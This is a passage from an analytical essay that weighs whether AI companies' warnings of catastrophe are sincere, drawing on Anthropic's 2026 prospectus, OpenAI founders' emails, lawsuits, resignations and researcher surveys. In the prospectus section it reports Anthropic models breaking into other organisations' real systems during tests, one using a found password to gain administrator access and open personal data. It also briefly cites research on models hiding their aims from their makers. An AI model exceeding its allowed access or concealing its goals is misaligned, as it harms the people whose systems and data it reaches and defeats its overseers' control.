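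This explains Anthropic's revision well, but not OpenAI's failure to provide the computing power it had promised, which it could have done without anyone else's help. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't replace its old commitment with a firm conditional one. Anthropic could have promised to pause whenever two named competitors did, and let METR or a court decide whether they had. Such a promise wouldn't require Anthropic to pause unless those competitors did, and it would help bring about a joint slowdown if they were willing.

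Anthropic's record in particular fits a third explanation better than either of these, which is that its leaders honestly accept the safer-builder argument. Leaders who accept it should be willing to give up contracts, customers and months of sales, but not their position in the race, and Anthropic's leaders have done roughly that.

| Case | Cost to the company | What it gained | Who could undo it | Which way the evidence points |
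|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022–23 | Perhaps the lead in chatbots, though few foresaw this | Respect from safety-minded recruits | Anthropic | Sincere, moderately |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | A contract worth up to $200 million and a threat to billions in revenue | Public sympathy and new users | Anthropic, by giving in | Sincere, strongly, but not mainly about extinction |
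| OpenAI pauses training, 2026 | Two weeks of some training and a longer hold on its largest run | Fewer accidents and less blame | OpenAI | Hardly either way |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1, 2026 | An October launch | Good press and no faulty product to defend | OpenAI | Sincere, slightly |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–26 | Nothing, since it never had to pause | A reputation for caution | Anthropic, which did | Little about belief, but much about relying on promises |
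| OpenAI's promise of computing power, 2023 | Far less than it had promised | Recruits and good press | OpenAI, without telling anyone | Strategic, moderately |
| Musk signs the pause letter, 2023 | Nothing | Time to catch up, if others had paused | Nobody, since he promised nothing | Neither way |
| Anthropic admits METR's evaluators, 2026 | Staff time and public criticism | Credibility before its share sale | Anthropic | Sincere, moderately |

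## What companies tell investors, courts and each other in private

Companies choose which sacrifices and promises to show the public. They have less choice about what to tell investors, because the law requires them to list what could go wrong, and almost no choice about old emails once a court orders them to produce them. Disclosures to investors and emails produced in court are therefore good places to check whether a company's warnings stay consistent.

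The tobacco industry is the classic example of companies failing this test. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. For three decades afterward, the industry publicly denied that nicotine was addictive. An AI company that was bluffing would do the opposite, expressing alarm in public but not in private.

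### Anthropic's prospectus

An American company must publish a prospectus before it can sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains a 335-page prospectus. Risk factors fill 93 of those pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The risk factors for SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI and listed in June, filled 38 pages.

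The length of Anthropic's IPO risk disclosures is weaker evidence of extraordinary danger than it seems. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and poses no extinction risk, used 50,400.

The most widely quoted sentence, which Direct Message News prints in full, is more cautious than the headlines. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build and run it without proper safeguards. Mills reports a blunter passage, in which Anthropic admits that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic also discloses that four of its models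 got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and thinks Anthropic plays the danger down in it, partly by mentioning extinction only briefly and in the passive voice. The difference from what its leaders say elsewhere is easy to see:

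| Subject | To the public | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | Amodei has put it at 10% to 25% | Unnamed people have raised concerns |
| AI that improves AI | A reason to consider a coordinated pause | The core of the business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it |
| Slowing down | Anthropic will take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe | A "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier |

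*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate. One would expect lawyers to use a softer tone on that subject, whatever their client believed.

The second row is more awkward for Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported that in June the company wrote of recursive self-improvement that "people outside AI companies should be involved in this deliberation". By October, according to Mowshowitz, it was telling investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't get AI to improve AI. So Anthropic invited the public to help decide whether AI should improve itself, and sold shares in a business that depends on it doing so. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the race, accuses its leaders of warning about self-improvement in public while boasting of it to investors as a "competitive advantage".

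This is mostly a difference of emphasis. Anthropic had already told the public that AI was speeding up its research, and it told investors that this might take AI "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". But the emphasis changes with the audience in ways that suit the company.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as setting the same conditions for slowing down as Amodei's September essay. Amodei went further than either document when he promised, while ringing the opening bell at the Nasdaq, to take as long as necessary. Shareholders can sue a listed company over false statements, but American courts usually dismiss vague assurances as "puffery", so the promise binds Anthropic to very little.

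### Why lawyers write such sentences

The State of AI argues that what Anthropic says in its prospectus counts for more than its earlier warnings, because its managers are legally liable for the prospectus and had faced no penalty for talking about extinction before. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can indeed sue if a prospectus contains a false statement or leaves out an important fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

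But this liability is lopsided, because shareholders sue over dangers a company hid, while hardly anyone sues over a disclosed danger that never arrived. If leaving out extinction carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 billion judgment, including it would save $5 million on average, so even a lawyer who thought the idea was nonsense would include it. Anthropic had even less choice than most companies, since any plaintiff could have quoted its chief executive's own estimate against it.

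The risk of being sued makes companies' concrete statements more reliable. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for saying that users' data might be misused when, they alleged, it already had been. A company that knows its models have broken into other people's computers is therefore unwise to say only that they could. Anthropic's disclosure of those four break-ins is good evidence that the danger is real, but much weaker evidence of what its leaders believe.

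The law also requires companies to disclose only what might hurt shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else. For example, Anthropic writes that capabilities may outpace safety measures, but the harm it then names is to its own reputation and business.

### How far the prospectus should move an observer

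An outsider might think Anthropic is as likely to be sincere as strategic. If 98% of sincere companies and 95% of strategic ones would print the warning after their leaders had said in public what Anthropic's had, reading it should raise the outsider's belief that Anthropic is sincere from 50% to 51%.

SpaceX is some evidence that the law requires less than that. Musk has been warning about AI for longer than Anthropic has existed, and SpaceX sells AI as well as rockets. But Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to such "existential extremes", so SpaceX's lawyers seem to have used milder language. If only 70% of strategic companies would have printed the warning, belief that it is sincere rises to 58%.

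The softened wording, by contrast, is evidence against sincerity. If 70% of sincere companies and 85% of strategic ones would tone down the danger for investors, the two pieces of evidence together leave the outsider about 54% confident that the company is sincere. Lawyers wrote the prospectus for a legal purpose, and people read far too much into it when they treat it as proof that Anthropic means its warnings, or as a confession.

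The toning down counts against the version of the marketing theory in which talk of extinction sells shares. A cynical company that believed this would have put vivid talk of extinction in the founders' letter at the front. The founders wrote there, as Ortutay quotes them, that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good". OpenAI's prospectus would be a useful comparison, but its offering is now expected next year, according to Parekh.

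### What investors were offered

According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), Anthropic also told investors that AI would change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet had. Its revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, and Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026) adds that half of the 500 largest American companies pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that these payments came to less than 0.1% of their expenses in the third quarter. If that share rose to 1%, Anthropic's revenue from them would rise more than tenfold.

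To serve that demand, Anthropic has promised to buy computing power on a very large scale. Fried quotes an investor's figure of $637 billion, about nine and a half years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Many of these contracts require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the chips, though one of the largest, with SpaceX, lets either side cancel with 90 days' notice. In the terms used for costly signals, Anthropic has tied its hands, but the commitment is to growth. The minimum payments make a slowdown more expensive, so for an outsider the contracts are better evidence of what the company expects to do than its risk factors are.

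Anthropic wrote much less about the cost of safety in its September draft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company called the returns on its safety spending unclear and didn't say how much it spent. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July.

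Anthropic told investors that they would have little say. On the cover of the filing, it explains that it has a legal duty to balance shareholders' profits against the long-term benefit of humanity, that a trust with no financial stake will choose most of the directors, and that the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. A purely commercial company might want founder control too, and many technology firms have it. But with this arrangement, the founders can't blame the stock market if Anthropic races from now on.

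None of this put investors off. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 but sold 980 million at $83. It raised about a third more than the original offering would have brought in at the midpoint of that price range. Even Will Hobbs, an investment chief who found the price too high, cited competition and the size of the market rather than extinction.

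The sale reveals almost nothing about whether the buyers believed the warning. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raises a question that investors can mostly ignore. Someone choosing between Anthropic shares and government bonds loses everything either way if humanity dies out, so a 10% chance of extinction is no reason to prefer the bonds. Only smaller disasters should lower the price, such as a ban, a ruinous lawsuit or an accident that drives customers away. The sale also can't show whether the warning helped, since nobody sold the same shares without it.

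### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

Private conversations would be a better test of sincerity than a prospectus, but outsiders rarely hear them. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* alleges that Anthropic's Jack Clark talks about AI safety in public but sounds little different from OpenAI's lobbyists on extinction when he meets officials. This is so far one critic's allegation, but it would be serious evidence against Anthropic if several officials confirmed it.

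Much more evidence is available about OpenAI. Musk sued the company and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable purpose. He put old emails in his court filings, and OpenAI published others on its website to embarrass him.

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He was making the safer-builder argument in private more than six months before OpenAI was announced. Early in 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, by then part of Google, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. His private alarm was consistent with his public statements, since in 2014 he had told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat.

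Musk's message is better evidence than Altman's. Altman was asking Musk, who was very rich, for support and knew what he was afraid of, so his email could have been a sales pitch even though it was private.

The emails match the founders' public statements less well on openness. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to the other founders that they should become "less open" as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was right for now partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." So the founders let the public and their own recruits believe in a principle that they regarded as temporary. But Sutskever's reason for becoming less open was safety. The founders were discussing an essay arguing that publishing everything could help someone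 unscrupulous build a dangerous AI. On this point they were more worried in private than in public, which is the opposite of what their emails would show if they had been bluffing.

Musk told his colleagues at OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI later said that Musk gave the non-profit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million.

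The founders' worst quarrel was over control. In 2017 they agreed that they needed a company to pay for computing power, and Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of it. Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, replied that the plan could give Musk absolute control over AGI. He reminded Musk that they had started OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis would create. In the same email he asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected with his political goals. Meanwhile, Brockman wrote in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The lawsuit later made the diary public.

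These messages make it very hard to argue that OpenAI's founders made up the danger. They also show that fear, ambition and dislike of Google were mixed from the start, sometimes in the same paragraph, as we would expect if the founders' motives had shaped their beliefs. In these emails, the founders wrote more about Hassabis, Musk or Google controlling AGI than about AI escaping human control, which is the danger in most of today's extinction warnings. The emails are therefore stronger evidence that the founders sincerely feared a rival winning than that they sincerely feared extinction.

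Musk and OpenAI each chose which messages to publish with the aim of winning a lawsuit. Musk wanted OpenAI's founders to look like idealists who later sold out, so he had a reason to pick emails about safety and the public good. OpenAI wanted to show that Musk wanted control. The messages also date from before OpenAI had a product, so they don't show what Altman believed when he endorsed pacing in 2026.

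In October 2025, Sutskever confirmed under oath in the same case that before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he had sent it a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". If he was right, outsiders should give less weight to anything Altman says, whether alarming or reassuring. But Sutskever admitted that much of his material came from a single colleague and that he hadn't checked it with others, and Altman was back in his job within days. Sutskever also testified about an argument that week over whether the company would collapse without Altman. Helen Toner, then a director, said that letting it collapse could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. That she said this in a closed meeting, about a company worth tens of billions of dollars, suggests she didn't regard the mission as marketing.

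### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

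The plaintiffs don't need to know whether those leaders were sincere. Once a chief executive has said that a product might kill everyone, it is difficult to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Senator Sanders said that a separate suit, which California brought against OpenAI in November, was about "knowingly" building models without safeguards, and a public warning is an easy way to prove that a company knew of a risk.

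But warnings alone won't be enough to win the Public Citizen case. California's unfair competition law lets a judge order a company to stop what it is doing, but private plaintiffs have to show that they have already lost money or property, and a forecast of extinction doesn't show that.

In their replies, the companies could argue that the danger is too speculative for a court to act on. If Anthropic's lawyers argued that, they would be telling a judge nearly the opposite of what Amodei tells the public. That would be a clearer inconsistency than anything in the prospectus, though it wouldn't prove him insincere, since lawyers use any argument that might work. If they argued instead that the danger is real and that Anthropic handles it carefully, they would be taking some legal risk to stay consistent with his public warnings.

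Legal exposure could make later warnings more credible or just rarer, depending on how large it is. Suppose a warning brings any company attention worth $100 million, and a sincere company would pay another $150 million to alert people. If the expected legal cost is $50 million, sincere and insincere companies both warn. At $180 million, only sincere companies do, so a warning shows that the company is sincere. At $300 million, neither kind warns, and the public no longer hears even the sincere warnings.

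The present cost is probably near the low end. Meta is also a defendant, although Zuckerberg has mostly played down the danger, so keeping quiet doesn't keep a company out of court. If judges accept one executive's warning as evidence about frontier AI in general, silence will protect other companies even less. Companies that sell shares also face pressure to disclose risks, because investors can sue them for omitting a known danger.

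Together, the two pressures are more likely to change how companies warn than whether they warn. Lawyers can satisfy both with sentences like the one in Anthropic's prospectus, which mentions extinction, attributes the worry to others and gives no odds. A careful lawyer would remove numbers first. So if the chief executive of a listed company keeps saying 10% to 25% in public while a case like this one is pending, that is better evidence of sincerity than when the same person said it in 2023.

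## What people with less to gain say

If AI companies warned of catastrophe only because it was good for business, people with nothing to sell should be much less worried. Comparing the two groups is a useful but rough test, because people far from the industry often know less about it, and those who speak up tend to have strong views.

### Warnings from before the companies

Fear of intelligent machines is older than any company that could profit from it. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in the mid-1960s, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Good was hopeful at first, and wrote that humanity's survival depended on soon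 building a machine far smarter than people. In 1998, still with no AI company to promote, he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be "extinction".

Yudkowsky has warned about AI since before DeepMind existed and has never had an AI product to sell. But his research institute depends on donors who share his fears, and in 2025 he published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

These people's warnings show that the companies didn't invent the danger to sell their products. But the companies could still be insincere now, cynically using a fear that already existed.

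### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton left Google in 2023, at age 75, saying he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. Axios reports that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% to 20%. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% in 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects such estimates, lists Amodei at 10% to 25% and Musk at 10% to 30%.

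So the two professors are about as worried as the two company heads. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since Amodei's covers any civilisation-scale disaster and Hinton's covers only extinction. But if the fear were purely commercial, the professors' figures should be close to zero.

Both men became much more worried in 2023, just after AI had improved dramatically. Neither had anything new to gain from frightening people, and Hinton had a reason to resist the idea that AI is dangerous, because it makes his life's work look like a mistake.

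They have gained other things since. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. His research now depends partly on money from people who were already afraid of AI. Still, an AI company would probably have paid him far more.

### People who left at a price

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He told the New York Times that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though according to the newspaper his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. After the terms became public in May, OpenAI said it would not take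 anyone's shares, so he apparently lost nothing. But he had expected to lose them, and few people would risk most of their wealth for the right to repeat a warning they thought was false.

After three years working at OpenAI and then Anthropic, Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. A selfish person would have waited for the shares, especially with a share sale coming.

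Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, so if warnings raise the value of AI companies, he could profit from his own. But he accused OpenAI by name of acting irresponsibly, which seems unlikely to raise its value.

His complaint was more measured than the headlines. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was real but too weak for the pressure on them. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. Someone who wanted revenge or as much attention as possible would probably have alleged misconduct. He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China inside Anthropic, which he said could help justify pushing ahead. His account is first-hand evidence, though from one short-term employee, that Anthropic's staff may believe the safer-builder argument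 because it suits them.

Coxon did gain fame from his post, and Nolan reports that he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company's shares began trading.

Other resignations are weaker evidence. Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research at Anthropic, wrote when he left that "the world is in peril". But his letter was about several crises, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. He had also worked there since 2023, so he had probably already earned some of his shares.

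### Evan Hubinger's 10%

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger publicly backed him. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making AI pursue the aims people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

Hubinger had far more to gain from Anthropic's success than Coxon did, and he posted this weeks before the company offered shares to the public. Axios reported that many people saw his post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the British politician Darren Jones mentioned the suspicion of "marketing hype" in a letter calling for a treaty on superintelligence.

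The rest of the post is hard to explain as marketing. Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find one. A company that advertises through fear needs customers to believe it can handle the danger, and he told investors that Anthropic couldn't yet. Anthropic's spokesperson sounded much more like an advertisement, calling the company's safeguards some of the strongest in the industry.

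Hubinger also said things that helped Anthropic. He thought the company was trying its best, and he stressed that current models, the ones on sale, posed little risk. But he was already writing about the danger he fears in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, as lead author of a paper on how a trained model might develop aims of its own and hide them from its makers.

### What ordinary researchers say

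Surveys are a better guide than famous names, because they include people who would never have volunteered an opinion. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, ran the largest one in October 2023. They wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 replied, or 15%. Some of them received one of three questions about extinction, two of which an earlier survey had also asked in 2022:

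| What is the chance that … | Median in 2022 (answers) | Median in 2023 (answers) | Mean in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) | 16.2% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes it? | 10% (162) | 10% (661) | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause it within 100 years? | – | 5% (655) | 14.4% |

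Between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave a chance of at least 10%. Many of the researchers were also skeptical of other people's concerns. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them, 55% blamed those concerns largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings of AI research.

The median was 5% for researchers in both industry and academia. If commercial interest produced the fear, industry researchers should have been more worried. But "industry" covers companies of all kinds, and staff at the frontier companies may differ from the rest.

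Researchers' fear of AI also didn't grow with the money in it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that machine-learning researchers in a 2016 survey gave a 5% chance that AI better than people at everything would turn out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer to a very similar question in 2023 was still 5%, even though ChatGPT had made AI a very valuable business by then.

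These numbers are rough. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median answer among researchers asked about loss of control was twice the median for the broader question, so wording alone can change the answers a lot.

The low response rate might also have biased the results. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as others, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague and found no sign of a large bias. Even 23% would be too many people for company marketing to explain.

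### Where distance from the companies does matter

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Twenty of them ranked this automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Nine of the 25 were academics, so the twenty included at least four academics. But the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers, who more often saw a clear path from automated research to explosive progress.

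Company researchers attributed this to what they had seen at work, where earlier objections to fast progress had failed one after another. Sceptics answered that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need investors. Academics also had an incentive to hold their views. One PhD student said that people who raise the subject at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". By autumn 2026 METR was measuring how much AI had already sped up Anthropic's research, so the company researchers were at least right about the direction.

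This was a small study, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations and the interviewers' contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviewers also used Anthropic's Claude to sort some of the answers.

Anthropic's own survey found a wider gap. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The survey sampled 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults (Zhou, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, 2026). The two groups saw today's AI in much the same way, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

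Staff therefore seem to believe the company's forecasts of very powerful AI, though their shares will be worth more if the forecasts come true. The survey's key findings are about abilities and jobs, not extinction, so they don't show how many staff agree with Hubinger.

In a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports. Most of these people have nothing to gain from saying so, but they have heard the companies' warnings for years, and few could judge whether those warnings are sound.

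Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, are the least worried group. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, held a tournament in which their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The AI experts' median was 3%. This is the best evidence that people outside the field are less alarmed, but superforecasters have underestimated AI. In the same tournament they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

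The institute now polls the same panel repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that this can show who changes their mind appropriately when new evidence arrives.

### Why so much agreement counts for less

People who fear AI are more likely to choose to work on its dangers. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 AI researchers are very worried, and that 20% of the worried ones and 2% of the others go into safety research. The field then has 200 very worried people and 180 others, so more than half of safety researchers are very worried, compared with a tenth of all AI researchers. Career choices alone produce this difference, without anyone learning anything new about AI.

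The audience at an event on AI risk at Harvard shows how strong this effect can be. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That is ten times the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, though a small change to the question may explain part of the gap.

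Many of the people who warn about AI know each other, read the same writers and take money from the same donors. Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic. Open Philanthropy paid for the survey by Grace and colleagues and helped to fund Bengio's non-profit. Amodei leads Anthropic's staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). When a thousand employees agree with him, many of them may have picked up the opinion from him or from each other rather than reached it independently.

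People can also become more extreme without being paid for it. Ng wrote in The Batch that he had seen people make mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention and praise, and grow more alarmist over time. He added that people feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before. That pressure would explain why someone kept warning after the evidence weakened, but it applies equally to people known for saying that AI is safe.

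### The sceptics' interests

LeCun, whose estimate *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists as below 0.01%, has a larger commercial stake than most people who warn about AI. He worked for Meta, formerly Facebook, from 2013 to 2025, and his own company is now developing an alternative to language models. So he gains if investors think AI is safe, and also if they think his competitors' models are a dead end.

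Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, are harder to dismiss because they don't sell AI. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, which leaves time to control it. But they do have a reputation to protect. They wrote *AI Snake Oil* and publish a newsletter named after the essay, so it would be awkward for them to warn that AI might kill everyone. Much like Bengio, they have fame and research careers tied to one side of the argument, but no AI company.

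Some sceptics may be calm because they haven't studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. But people who are already worried have more reason to think about the question, so the difference doesn't show that thinking about it causes worry.

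### Sincere people who disagree

Commercial interest can't explain most of the alarm about AI. The alarm began before the companies existed, it is about as common in universities as in industry, and some people have risked a lot of money to express it. An executive could still exploit other people's sincere fears. But so many people with no shares to protect believe AI is dangerous that it isn't suspicious for an executive to believe it too, especially one who said so before owning any shares.

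Support for the safer-builder argument drops much more among people with less to gain. Hinton, Bengio, Kokotajlo and Coxon all fear AI about as much as the company heads do, or more, but none of them thinks the companies should be racing to build it. We would expect this if the company heads honestly believed in the danger but their case for building AI first were shaped by what they stand to gain. Selection weakens this evidence, though, because people who reject the safer-builder argument are the most likely to leave the companies. Paul Christiano, by contrast, returned to OpenAI after leaving and warning about AI for years. He joined its board in September 2026 while saying that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence without better safety methods.

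The comparison is much weaker evidence of whether the warnings are true. In 2016 Hinton, speaking as a scientist who knew the technology better than almost anyone, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, accepts that AI's leaders may be sincere but still thinks the public should treat them as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong".

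People without a commercial stake also disagree about the risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that experts have no consensus on how likely loss of control is. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of extinction, because there are no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate it from.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) traces the arguments about AI that guests made on a popular podcast. It compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.9%. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree on what AI can do now. But LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block attacks by other AI, much as spam filters block junk mail, and thinks people can correct mistakes as they go. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a complex,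 self-changing system free of faults forever, and that the first serious failure would leave no second chance. Knowing what either man owns doesn't help determine which forecast is right.
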